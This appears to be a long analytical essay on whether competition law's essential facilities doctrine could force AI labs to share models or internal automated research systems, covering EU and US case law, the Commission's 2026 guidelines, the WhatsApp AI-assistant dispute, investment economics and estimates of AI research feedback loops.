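*Bronner* (1998) set the strict test. Oscar Bronner published an Austrian daily newspaper with less than 4% of national circulation. Its competitor Mediaprint had 42% and reached 71% of newspaper readers, according to Quimbee's *Oscar Bronner GmbH & Co. KG v. Mediaprint*. Mediaprint ran the only national early-morning home delivery service for newspapers and refused Bronner's offer to pay to use it.

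In *Bronner* (1998), the European Court of Justice set three conditions for requiring a dominant firm to share a facility. The refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that wants access, the owner must have no objective justification, and the facility must be indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. Bronner, a newspaper publisher, failed the last condition because it could sell its paper by post and in shops, though less conveniently for readers, and because no technical, legal or economic obstacle prevented it from setting up its own delivery service.

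Bronner argued that its circulation was too small to support its own national delivery service. The judges replied that it would have to show that a second service would be uneconomic even for a newspaper about as large as Mediaprint's. Suppose national delivery costs €10 million a year regardless of the number of copies. A newspaper with 20,000 subscribers would pay €500 per subscriber, while one with 200,000 would pay €50, which is the relevant figure under the judges' test. Similarly, an AI start-up could not win by proving that it lacks the money to build a research system. It would have to show that building one would be uneconomic even for a company on the leading lab's scale.

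### Copyright and server software

In *IMS Health*, the Court added a condition for intellectual property. IMS sold drug companies regional sales figures for Germany, which it had divided into 1,860 areas. Its customers had helped design the areas and had built their systems around them, so a competitor, NDC, struggled to sell figures arranged in any other way. IMS refused to license the area structure to NDC.

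In *IMS Health* (2004), the European Court of Justice told the German court that, when deciding whether IMS's structure was indispensable, it had to consider how far customers had helped design it and what switching to another would cost them. To obtain a licence, NDC also had to be planning new products or services that IMS did not offer and customers might want, rather than essentially duplicating what IMS already sold.

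The Microsoft case later tested these conditions. In 1998, Sun Microsystems asked Microsoft for the information it needed to make its servers work as smoothly with Windows computers as Microsoft's own servers did, and Microsoft refused. The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million in 2004 and ordered it to disclose the information, and the EU's General Court upheld this in 2007. The court accepted that the refusal limited technical development by keeping competitors from bringing better servers to market, and it did not require Sun to name a particular new product that Microsoft had blocked. It also held that a few competitors surviving in small niches did not amount to effective competition.

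The difference between *IMS Health* and *Microsoft* would matter in a dispute over AI. A rival that wants to use a lab's research system to train a very similar model has a weak claim under either judgment. A rival that plans a model with abilities the lab doesn't offer could rely on *Microsoft*, and almost any rival can say that about its next model.

### Three cases outside the strict test

Since 2021 the Court of Justice has kept the *Bronner* conditions but applied them to fewer cases. Slovakia's regulator had required Slovak Telekom, the former telephone monopoly, to let competitors use its local lines. The company offered access on terms that the Commission found unfair, then argued that the Commission should have proved the lines indispensable. The Court rejected that argument in 2021 because the *Bronner* conditions protect a firm's freedom to decide whether to supply a competitor,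 and regulation had already taken that freedom away from Slovak Telekom. In *Trinko*, the US Supreme Court drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar situation, treating the existence of a regulator as a reason for antitrust courts not to intervene.

In *Google Shopping*, Google displayed its own price comparison service prominently in its search results while pushing competing services down the page. It argued that the *Bronner* test should apply because its competitors were asking for access to a facility. The Court of Justice of the EU (2024) rejected this argument because competitors already had access to the results page and were complaining about unfair conditions.

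Neither ruling helps a firm whose request the owner has simply refused, as in *Android Auto*. In 2018 Enel, an Italian energy company, launched an app that finds and reserves charging points for electric cars. It asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, at first because it had templates only for media and messaging apps, and later because of security and the resources needed to create a new template. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. In *Android Auto (C-233/23)*, Castillo de la Torre (2025), a director in the Commission's legal service writing in a personal capacity, says the authority had tried to "fit" the *Bronner* criteria by finding that drivers had no safe and convenient alternative.

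Google reasonably replied that access to Android Auto could hardly be indispensable. According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025), drivers were increasingly using Enel's app without it.

The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) that the *Bronner* condition, which requires access to be indispensable, does not apply where a dominant firm built a platform intending to let others use it. Refusal can then be an abuse even if access would only make the requesting firm's app more attractive. The owner may still refuse if a connection would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must build the template the app needs to connect within a reasonable time, and can ask for appropriate payment that takes account of its costs and lets it benefit. Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto*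 (2025) stresses that a firm may therefore have to create a connection that does not yet exist.

Italy's highest administrative court later upheld the finding of abuse but told the authority to recalculate the fine, according to Conventus Law's *The administrative court of appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision*.

### The Commission's 2026 guidelines

On 3 September 2026 the Commission adopted its first guidelines on how dominant firms unlawfully exclude competitors and withdrew its 2009 enforcement guidance, according to the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (2026). A 2024 draft would have let it presume harm from five kinds of conduct. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) reports that the draft was heavily criticised and that the final text, which took effect in October, partly changed the approach.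 The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* (2026) notes that the guidelines bind only the Commission, though national courts and authorities may follow them.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) separate "refusal to supply" from "access restrictions". A refusal to supply is a firm's refusal to share an input that it owns and developed solely for its own use. Strict conditions apply only to such refusals. The input must be impossible to duplicate in a realistic and viable way, unavailable elsewhere, and necessary for entering or staying in the market. The time needed to duplicate it also counts, which could help a rival lab if the market would move on before the lab could build its own research system.

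Any other limit on access is an access restriction, which can be unlawful even if the input is not indispensable. The Commission's examples include cutting off existing customers who compete with the owner, restricting an input developed for others to use, and delaying replies to requests for access. Harm is still more likely when the input is important to the firm seeking access, so restricting a trivial input would rarely support a case.

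The law firm Freshfields objects that the guidelines are not a neutral summary, because the Commission emphasises rulings that make its own enforcement easier. That is a fair warning about the document as a whole, but the main distinction on access comes directly from *Android Auto*, so the Commission had little room to change it.

### Where this leaves an AI lab

The developer of coding agents discussed earlier had paid a lab's list price for two years before the lab closed its account. In the United States, the developer's case would probably fail if the lab made more money by taking over the developer's customers. In Europe, if the lab is dominant, the Commission could treat the same transfer of customers as evidence of exclusion. The Commission's guidelines protect an existing customer that follows regular commercial practices and places ordinary orders. A developer that secretly used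 the model's answers to train a copy might lose that protection.

A start-up would also have a better case over price in the EU than in the US. Under *linkLine*, an American start-up that paid $100 for model access could do little when the lab launched its own assistant at $90. EU law treats this as a separate abuse, called a margin squeeze, and the start-up would not have to prove that the model was indispensable. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* summarises the test as whether an equally efficient competitor could operate profitably on a lasting basis given the gap between the two prices. Here, a competitor that paid $100 for access and matched the lab's $90 price would lose money on every sale.

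These rules cover the service the lab sells. A developer could use them to recover its account or get fairer terms, but they would not obviously entitle it to the model's parameters, the lab's research findings or any better model the lab keeps for internal use.

A research system that a lab built only for its own researchers remains subject to the strict *Bronner* test. A claim for access would still get further than in the United States, where a court might dismiss it because the lab had never sold the system. According to the European Commission, the *Bronner* test can apply to an input that nobody has ever traded, as long as potential buyers want it. The input also need not exist in a form that outsiders can use. In *Microsoft*, the company had to write up information that it had never set out for others, whereas the US Supreme Court in *Trinko* counted the need to build new systems against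 a duty to share. The claim against the lab would then depend on whether the system is indispensable, and therefore on whether other labs can build something comparable.

If the lab claimed intellectual property in the system, the access seeker would also have to meet the condition from *IMS Health* and *Microsoft*. But the legal scholar José Zapata Sevilla, in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, notes doubts about whether AI models qualify for intellectual property protection. Without that protection, the lab could not use this extra defence.

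The hardest case is a model that a lab uses internally for several months before selling it. Because the lab always meant others to use the model, an access seeker could argue that the strict test never applied. The lab would answer that the early version, with the tools around it, was for its own research. The wording favours the access seeker, but it would be odd if a lab had to share a model on the day training ended. Time for safety testing ought to be a good justification for waiting.

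Limited release raises a similar problem. The Court applied the strict test to Mediaprint even though it already delivered one newspaper it did not own, as part of a larger contract. A lab that lends its research system to a single partner might rely on this. If it signs up twenty drug companies, the system looks more like a platform built for others. Vandenborre, Frese and colleagues (2025), in *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms*, read *Android Auto* as making it risky to open an asset and then hinder particular users. A rule meant to promote access may therefore lead a cautious lab to keep its best systems entirely to itself.

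### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The closest live dispute concerns access to customers. Businesses can connect their software to WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, through a dedicated interface. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, said that WhatsApp users could once chat through it with ChatGPT, Perplexity, and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy banning general-purpose AI assistants from the interface, leaving only its own, Meta AI.

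Italy's authority was already investigating Meta for building Meta AI into WhatsApp, and it extended that case to the ban. The Commission opened its own investigation in December and sent Meta formal objections in February 2026 (European Commission, *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures*, 2026). Meta let the assistants back in on 4 March, but for a fee. The Commission issued further objections on 15 April and held a hearing on 5 May, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026).

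On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban. This was an interim measure, which requires an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the ban as a refusal of access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". This wording follows *Android Auto*, so the Commission did not have to show that WhatsApp was indispensable. The Commission also found that the fee was in practice equivalent to a ban.

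Meta said it would appeal, complaining that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use a paid product for free (Kelvin Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that in the full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that competitors did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified the ban. The Commission has not yet made a final ruling on whether Meta broke the law.

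Meta's point about need has some merit. ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, from a research centre sceptical of intervention, observes that ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity have other ways of reaching users, while smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke lack their own distribution channels. It also argues that AI markets are unlikely to settle on one dominant supplier, as earlier platform markets did, because new companies keep entering and raising money.

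The excluded companies had working assistants and wanted access to WhatsApp's users. They did not ask for Meta's models or research, so the case is poor support for a rival lab that wants those. It shows that European regulators can act on AI access in under eight months, compared with more than six years from Enel's request to the Court's ruling in *Android Auto*. Acting quickly was easier here because the Commission could restore the old terms. A research system that nobody outside the lab had used would have no old terms to restore.

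### An argument for keeping the test strict

Zapata Sevilla argued in 2024, before *Android Auto*, that EU law was already becoming too generous to firms seeking access to general-purpose AI models. Zapata Sevilla assumes that a few companies will dominate the market for these models and that other firms will build on them as they do on phone operating systems. Zapata Sevilla expects disputes mainly over the most capable and general models, because smaller ones have more substitutes.

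Zapata Sevilla's argument relies on the competition law scholar Nicolas Petit's view that big technology companies hold monopolies in their core businesses but compete hard against one another for new markets. For example, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI let it attack Google's search business. Zapata Sevilla reasons that if AI is one of these contested markets, authorities should protect the rewards that draw companies into it. One reward is the chance to sell products based on a company's own model. Forcing the company to share the model reduces that reward, and so reduces the incentive to improve the model.

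Others reply that these companies can easily afford the research out of monopoly profits from their older businesses. Zapata Sevilla answers that this leaves out expensive failures such as Windows Phone and Google Plus. Zapata Sevilla also warns against access regulation, which has kept expanding in telecommunications after more than twenty years of liberalisation. After *Slovak Telekom*, such regulation also removes the strict test.

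Zapata Sevilla accepts that indispensability may be too demanding for digital markets, where no physical barrier prevents a competitor from building an alternative, and proposes relaxing it considerably. Instead, a refusal would be illegal only if objective evidence, such as a sacrifice of short-term profit, showed that it could be explained only as an attempt to exclude competition. This test borrows from the American *Aspen* case. In practice, it might protect a lab more than *Bronner* does, because a lab can nearly always point to a shortage of chips or a security concern.

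*Android Auto* greatly weakens this position for models already on sale. The Court held that the owner's property rights and incentive to invest did not justify the strict test for a platform built for others to use. A lab that sells access has already decided that outside use is profitable, and it can still charge for that use. The Commission's reasoning in *Microsoft* also counts against Zapata Sevilla, because it judged that any harm to Microsoft's incentives mattered less than the innovation that disclosure would allow across the industry.

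Still, Enel was not trying to build a rival to Android Auto. A developer that wants model access to train a replacement threatens the lab's investment more than a charging app threatened Google's, and the Court has not considered such a case. *Bronner* still applies to internal research systems because of the same concern about incentives that Zapata Sevilla raises.

### Germany's written version

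EU countries may apply stricter national rules to a single firm's conduct. Germany has had an essential facilities clause in its competition statute since 1999. The current version, in section 19, covers a dominant firm's refusal to supply goods or services for adequate payment, including access to data (added in 2021), networks and other infrastructure. Access must be objectively necessary for operating in an upstream or downstream market, and the refusal must threaten to eliminate effective competition there. The owner can still justify the refusal. The clause doesn't mention AI models, but its general reference to goods and services could cover them. A rival lab would find the necessity requirement about as hard to meet as the one in *Bronner*.

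Section 19a of Germany's competition law lets the competition authority impose special duties on companies of "paramount significance" across markets, without proving that they dominate any one market. Zapata Sevilla doubts that the section's fixed list of prohibited conduct would cover every refusal of access to a model.

Section 20 might help a start-up more, because it protects firms that depend on a supplier, even a non-dominant one, and have no reasonable alternative. A company that had built its whole product around one lab's model could try to rely on it. The claim would fail if the company could easily switch to another lab's model.

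## Is the essential facilities doctrine sound?

Germany wrote an essential facilities clause into its competition statute, while Herbert Hovenkamp would prefer that American courts drop the doctrine. Maurer and Scotchmer quote a textbook in which he calls it "troublesome, incoherent, and unmanageable". Other scholars are more divided. Nachbar, another critic, complains that the doctrine is extremely popular among academics even though courts rarely apply it. The dispute is partly about legal logic and partly about whether forced sharing makes companies invest less. Economists have tested the second question, though never on anything much like an AI lab.

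### Areeda's six limits

The antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda set the terms of the argument in a 1989 article that called the essential facility "an epithet in need of limiting principles". A judge who labels something essential, Areeda thought, has announced a result without giving a reason for it. The article proposed six limits:

1. There is no general duty to share, and compulsory access should be very exceptional.
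2. One firm's facility is essential only if the plaintiff cannot compete effectively without it and has no practical alternative, and if the plaintiff itself matters to competition in the market.
3. A court should order access only if this is likely to improve competition substantially, by lowering prices or by raising output or innovation.
4. A legitimate business purpose always excuses a refusal.
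5. The owner's intent tells a court little, because every firm that turns a rival away hopes to limit competition.
6. No court should impose a duty that it cannot explain or adequately supervise.

The third limit could decide an AI case. Suppose a leading lab earns $20 billion a year in profit from its research agents and a court gives one rival access to them. If the rival charges the same prices as the lab and takes $5 billion of that profit, customers gain nothing, and Areeda would have refused the order.

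Nachbar doubts that the list has helped much. The first limit is vague, and the second mostly restates the test courts already use. The sixth fits poorly with *Trinko*. Areeda thought access might be practical where a regulator already controlled the terms, but the Supreme Court told courts to stay out in that situation.

Nikolas Guggenberger, who defends the doctrine, replies in Competition Policy International's *Essential Digital Facilities* (2023) that an exception to a general freedom will always lack a complete theory, and that lawmakers could tie the doctrine to firmer criteria. An Australian inquiry proposed criteria of this kind, according to the OECD's *The Essential Facilities Concept* (1996). A minister could declare a right of access if access was essential for effective competition in another market, the industry was important enough to the national economy, and the owner received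 a fair fee that took account of its own future need for capacity. The inquiry had electricity grids, pipelines, rail beds and ports in mind. It expected the test to exclude products and production processes, so a lab's internal research system would probably have failed it.

Clear limits still do not explain why anyone should have to share. Maurer and Scotchmer observe that nearly every reform since the 1970s has defined what the doctrine is not. They justify sharing by the gains from joint operation. This reasoning fits the St. Louis bridges well, but it fits less well for a research system that one lab built and runs efficiently by itself.

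### A poor fit with the rest of antitrust

Lipsky and Sidak argue in *Essential Facilities* (1999) that the doctrine conflicts with the purpose of antitrust law. Sidak had advised Microsoft, which was then fighting a government demand for access to Windows. Antitrust courts normally restore competition, for example by breaking up a cartel or undoing a merger. But a true essential facility is a single unit, such as a stadium or a pipeline, that nobody can usefully divide. Sharing it leaves the monopoly in place, so somebody has to regulate the price, which Lipsky and Sidak think is a job for a legislature and a regulator.

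Suppose a full pipeline carries 100,000 barrels of oil a day to a city, and a court orders its owner to carry 10,000 of those barrels for a competitor. The owner now ships 90,000 barrels of its own, but the city still receives 100,000, so there is no reason to expect the price to fall. To help consumers, the court would also have to order the owner to enlarge the pipeline. Lipsky and Sidak knew of no American case in which a plaintiff had even asked for that.

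A lab with no idle chips is in much the same position as the pipeline's owner. But unlike companies shipping the same oil, two labs with identical agents may try different ideas, so dividing the agents' time between them could lead to more useful research or less.

Frischmann and Waller, in *Essential Facilities, Infrastructure, and Open Access*, think critics exaggerate the burden on courts. In most cases, they say, the judge only has to decide whether the owner treats a competitor worse than its other customers or its own business. Judges routinely make such comparisons in employment discrimination cases. The owner or a regulator has usually set the terms already, and the court can extend them to the competitor.

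That answer works well for a model on sale. For an unreleased research system, the only users to compare a competitor with are the lab's own staff, who see the code, help fix the agents and pay nothing. No court could put a competitor in that position without making it part of the lab. Lipsky and Sidak themselves accept that the doctrine does least harm when many firms already share a facility, it has spare capacity, and the newcomer wants the existing terms. An unreleased system meets none of these conditions.

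Lipsky and Sidak would also exempt intellectual property entirely. Patent and copyright law reward inventors in proportion to the value of what they create, but under the doctrine, the duty to share an invention grows with its value and the difficulty of copying it. Vaheesan (2010), in *Reviving an Epithet*, would do nearly the opposite, leaving pipes and wires to regulators and applying the doctrine to a small group of intangible assets that have in practice become natural monopolies, meaning one supplier can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could.

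Lipsky and Sidak's economic concern applies to AI labs even where their legal one does not. Henderson and Lemley think that copyright largely does not cover a model's parameters or its output, so an access order might not conflict with any copyright. But a lab without that protection depends more on secrecy. If a competitor obtained the parameters and leaked them, the lab might have little legal power to stop others from using them.

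Their argument about time is stronger. They say the only shopping mall in a new suburb may be essential to a retailer until a second mall opens. Courts have failed to recognise that the duty to provide access should then end. Any order covering AI research would need a review date, probably within months.

### Does the doctrine identify a wrong?

A monopolist violates section 2 of the Sherman Act only through anticompetitive conduct. The doctrine's four elements, which come from MCI's case against AT&T, require proof of a refusal but not proof that the refusal was anticompetitive, which is why Nachbar calls it a doctrine "in name only". A plaintiff who can prove monopoly power and anticompetitive conduct wins under ordinary law, so the doctrine makes a difference only when the plaintiff can't explain what the owner did wrong. Adding the missing element would therefore make the doctrine redundant.

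Nachbar tests this on a 1992 Supreme Court case. Kodak had refused to sell copier parts to independent repair firms, which had no other source for them. The firms could have met all four elements, but Nachbar thinks their case was convincing because of a wider pattern of conduct aimed at excluding them. Evidence of that pattern would have been irrelevant under the essential facilities test. Nachbar would keep access as a remedy for proven violations. He also thinks asking whether an input is essential could help courts measure market power, which they now measure mainly by market share.

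This objection seems right for courts, but it is much weaker against a statute such as the one that opened local telephone lines, because a legislature can require access without finding wrongdoing.

In *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022), Erik Hovenkamp (a different scholar from Herbert) traces the renewed debate about the duty to deal to the rise of platforms such as Google, Facebook and Amazon. In a 2023 article for Competition Policy International, he proposes two tracks for refusals to deal. If a firm uses control of a platform to shut competitors out of a neighbouring market, courts should treat the refusal like tying. Nearly all other refusals should stay legal, because some plaintiffs only want to free-ride. For example, a small media company unsuccessfully sued the PGA Tour for the right to publish live golf scores that the tour had collected with its own new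 technology. Like the distinction between primary and secondary refusals in the Invisalign case, the two tracks would help a start-up that builds on a lab's model far more than a rival that wants the lab's research agents.

### Roads, networks and platforms

The doctrine's defenders still need to explain why only some assets should be shared. Frischmann and Waller find a reason in the economics of infrastructure. A resource counts as infrastructure if many people can use it at once, people want it mainly as an input, and it goes into a wide range of goods and services. Roads, power grids and the internet qualify.

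The range of uses matters because some uses benefit people who pay nothing. If a road's owner sells space to the highest bidder, a truck carrying electronics will outbid a family driving to a town meeting. The meeting may benefit the whole town, but the family will pay only for its own share of the benefit. Nobody can easily measure such benefits, so neither the owner nor the government is good at picking the best users. Frischmann and Waller conclude that it is often better to give everyone access on equal terms.

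The published version of *Revitalizing Essential Facilities* (Waller and Frischmann, 2008) says that this theory "comprehensively defines" which facilities are essential. That overstates the theory's role, since the draft keeps the four elements and uses the theory only to make courts more comfortable applying them. For assets that serve purely commercial production, such as sports stadiums, the draft would apply the doctrine more narrowly than courts have.

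Basic research is on their list of infrastructure. A lab's findings fit the criteria well, but agent time fits less well when the chips are busy. A system that only builds one company's next commercial model has few uses outside that company. The theory is most persuasive for a university that would use the agents to study diseases or climate and publish the results, but a university usually has no claim under competition law.

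Marina Lao's *Networks, Access, and "Essential Facilities"* (2009) defends access to networks, although Maurer and Scotchmer note that even she calls the doctrine "undertheorized". A newcomer can copy the equipment of a network, such as a payment card system, without gaining its users, so a better product may still fail. This is a sound reason to make networks connect with each other, but it hardly applies to an internal research system, which a lab could build without persuading anyone else to join.

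*The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy* (Guggenberger, 2021) deals mainly with digital platforms. Guggenberger notes that Democrats and Republicans in the US House of Representatives both endorsed access rights in 2020, and discloses past consulting for entities whose interests conflict with those of Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple. In their work on St. Louis, Reiffen and Kleit argued that a monopolist can collect its whole profit through the access price. Guggenberger replies that this is true only if the monopolist faces no competition at all, customers use the two products in fixed proportions, and the neighbouring market is perfectly competitive.

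Critics also say that a platform gains from having thriving businesses built on it. Guggenberger agrees, but only for young platforms, because a platform that dominates its market can safely close itself off and take over its partners' business. A lab that sells model access could likewise welcome start-ups while it needs customers and later cut off the most successful ones. Critics warn too that judges may order sharing by mistake. Guggenberger replies that the critics rely on anecdotes and ignore the cases in which judges wrongly allow a refusal. That is fair, but Guggenberger offers no count of either kind of mistake.

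### What sharing does to a $10 billion bet

The best-known objection, which the Supreme Court also made in *Trinko*, is that a company will not build what it expects to have to share. A hypothetical example shows how this could happen and when it would not. Suppose a lab can spend $10 billion on a new research system that has a 30% chance of working. The lab earns $40 billion, before subtracting the $10 billion, if the system works and nothing if it fails. Having to share a working system with rivals would cut the $40 billion to $25 billion.

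| If the system works, the lab | Earnings on success | Expected earnings (30%) | Expected gain after the $10bn cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps it | $40bn | $12bn | $2bn |
| shares it for nothing | $25bn | $7.5bn | –$2.5bn |
| shares it for $8.3bn | $33.3bn | $10bn | $0 |
| shares it for $15bn | $40bn | $12bn | $2bn |

The rivals who pay the access charge did not share the risk. The lab has to recover the cost of its failures from its successes, so on average it needs $33.3 billion from each success to break even. If the court looks only at the successful project's $10 billion cost, earnings of $25 billion seem generous and $8.3 billion in access charges looks like profiteering.

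The lab also has to guess how likely it is to be ordered to share. Each percentage point of risk that it will have to share for nothing lowers its expected profit by $45 million, so the project remains worthwhile until that risk reaches about 44%. The risk is tiny in the United States, where no plaintiff won a final judgment in a refusal-to-deal case between *Trinko* and 2023, according to Erik Hovenkamp's article for Competition Policy International. The objection is much stronger against a statute that guarantees access.

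The argument that forced sharing deters investment is also weak if the lab would invest anyway. With a 60% chance of success, the project would have an expected gain of $5 billion even if the lab had to share for free. Competition can also lead the lab to invest. If staying out of the race would lose the lab $5 billion of its existing profit to rivals, it would do better to go ahead with a project that has an expected loss of $2.5 billion.

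Even when sharing stops some projects, later inventions may make up for them. Suppose ten labs each consider a project like this one, and about three would succeed. If a sharing rule deters two labs, the expected number of successes falls to 2.4. Since 2.4 successes worth $125 billion each equal three worth $100 billion each, the public still comes out ahead if sharing makes each success more than 25% more valuable, though whether it does has to be tested empirically.

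### Bell's patents after 1956

The most useful evidence comes from AT&T's 1956 settlement with the US government, which had sued the company in 1949 for monopolising telephone equipment. AT&T agreed to license its nearly 8,000 existing patents, many of them from Bell Laboratories, free of charge, and to license future patents for reasonable royalties. It also had to stay out of almost every business except telecommunications.

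Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. They compared Bell's patents with others of the same age and technical field that had been cited as often before the lawsuit. Citations to Bell's patents rose after the settlement, by about 17% in the first five years according to a 2017 version of the study. Small and young companies accounted for most of the increase.

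All of the increase came from outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, free patents made no measurable difference because AT&T's local telephone companies kept buying their equipment from AT&T's own manufacturer. Competitors could use the inventions but had almost nobody to sell to. The settlement also kept AT&T out of the markets where innovation rose, and some newcomers may have been responding to AT&T's absence as much as to the free patents.

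The study found little sign that Bell cut back its own research, but Bell was unusual because it had a regulated monopoly, so its telephone customers could keep paying for the laboratory. A lab that relies on investors who expect large profits might react quite differently.

### Telephone lines and investment

The rules that made telephone companies lease out their lines provide a more direct test of the incentive objection. In *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (2012), Grajek and Röller followed more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 European countries over ten years. Strict access rules and low investment might occur together simply because regulators react to what companies build, so the study estimated effects in both directions. Stricter rules reduced investment by the established companies and by the average entrant, although entrants as a group invested more because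 there were more of them. Regulators also tended to tighten the rules where established companies invested more, which gave those companies another reason to invest less.

Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2015) reached a more favourable view in *Unbundling the Incumbent*, using detailed local data from across the United Kingdom. Entrants that leased lines from BT, the established company, increased the number of broadband customers only in the early years. But they kept improving service quality, because they installed their own equipment and offered faster connections than BT. Competition from cable, which had its own wires and no duty to share them, increased both take-up and quality.

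These results conflict less than they seem to, since one study counted spending and the other looked at what customers got. Lower spending isn't always a loss, because some of the money would have paid for a second set of wires to the same houses. But the incentive problem persisted with newer technology. *Speeding Up the Internet* (Briglauer, Cambini and Grajek, 2018) found that stricter access rules reduced established companies' investment in fibre in 27 EU countries, while cable companies' investment did not change.

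### From a finished network to a capacity to invent

The Bell evidence applies best to a lab's findings. It suggests that a lab required to license old training methods would help newcomers most in fields where it does not compete, such as drug design or materials. It is a weaker guide to what a rival lab would do with those methods. Bell's patents were already public, so other companies needed only permission to use them. An AI lab keeps many of its best methods secret, so an order would also have to make the lab disclose them. The free licences also covered only inventions that Bell had already paid for. Ordering a lab to share each new generation of its system would be much closer to the $10 billion example, because the lab would know about the order before it spent the money.

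The finding that access rules discouraged upgrades probably applies to automated AI research too, because a research system needs constant spending to stay ahead. Regulators would probably also repeat their habit of tightening the rules where companies had invested most, so the lab that spent the most on automated research would have good reason to expect the first access order.

The results for entrants are harder to apply to AI research. Leasing a telephone line doesn't help a company lay its own cable, so leasing can easily replace building. A company that rents research agents can use them to design a better research system, so access might lead it to build more. Once it has built better agents, however, it will stop paying for the lab's, whereas a telephone company went on collecting rent for its line. An access charge based on lost sales alone would therefore be too low.

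## Could rivals match a leading lab's automated research without access to it?

A company that can build equally good research agents does not need to rent a leader's. European judges would ask whether building a second system would be uneconomic even for a company of the leader's size, and American courts ask whether a competitor could reasonably duplicate the leader's system. Being six months behind is not enough under either test. The rival would have to show that it cannot catch up, or that it would do so too late to compete. Whether it can show this depends largely on whether a small lead in automated research grows, holds steady or shrinks.

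### A loop that may speed up or fade

A lab's AI systems find better training methods and cheaper ways to run models. The lab uses these to build its next system, which does the research faster or better. Chan and colleagues estimate that expert-level models with today's running costs could do the work of about 20 million people on OpenAI's chips, give or take a factor of ten. Those chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 of them on a task that takes a researcher one working day. A rival with a tenth of the chips could still do the work of about two million people.

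But ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A standard equation from the economics of innovation combines the two effects:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of a lab's software, E is the amount of research labour, λ is how much extra labour adds to progress, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because better software gets more research out of the same chips. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, progress speeds up because growth in research labour outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Progress slows if r is below 1 and continues at the same rate if r equals 1.

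Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and calculate what would happen if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress. The first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months and each later one 76% as long as the last, so progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

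The estimates of r are very uncertain. The 90% ranges for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last rules out fading. The data also come from years when labs were adding chips quickly, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from the chips, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that labs make after the main training run, which would make it higher.

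### Bottlenecks for leaders and followers

Even with r above 1, a shortage of something else could slow the leader. Some shortages would let a follower catch up, while others would hurt the follower more than the leader.

Computing power is probably the most important input. Researchers have to test ideas on chips, and nobody knows whether those tests must grow in step with the largest training runs. If they must, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause a runaway acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to final training runs, so a rival that wants to do the same research would mostly need computing power for experiments.

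Some methods also work much better at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings big gains in large training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. A rival could learn such a method but gain little from it without enough chips.

Data is a more evenly shared problem, because the leading labs all draw on the same internet, and the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. The labs increasingly train models on problems with checkable answers instead. This suits AI research quite well, because an agent can change some code and see whether it runs faster.

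Tasks that agents can't do would limit a leading lab's advantage. If half the cost of training a model comes from a process that agents can't improve, agents could at most halve the total cost, and then the gains would stop. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a "growth spurt". A rival whose agents hit the same limit a few months later would then have caught up.

Training runs also take time, currently three months or more for some models. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows mathematically how this limits a lab's progress. However much research the lab does, an improvement takes effect only once it is part of the next system. If each development cycle lasts six months and multiplies a small gain by 1.5, the gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. A leading lab with highly capable agents would therefore want to shorten its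 cycles, for example by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

### How strong the loop is now

The estimates of r assume full automation, which no lab has reported reaching. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough at today's level of automation to keep research accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Claude Opus 4.7.

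They estimate that a lab needs algorithms roughly 15% more efficient to gain one point on the index. They have little data on how labs divide their research spending, so they assume research effort has grown at the same rate as algorithmic efficiency. On that assumption, 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more research. Acceleration therefore sustains itself only if each new point makes research at least 15% more productive.

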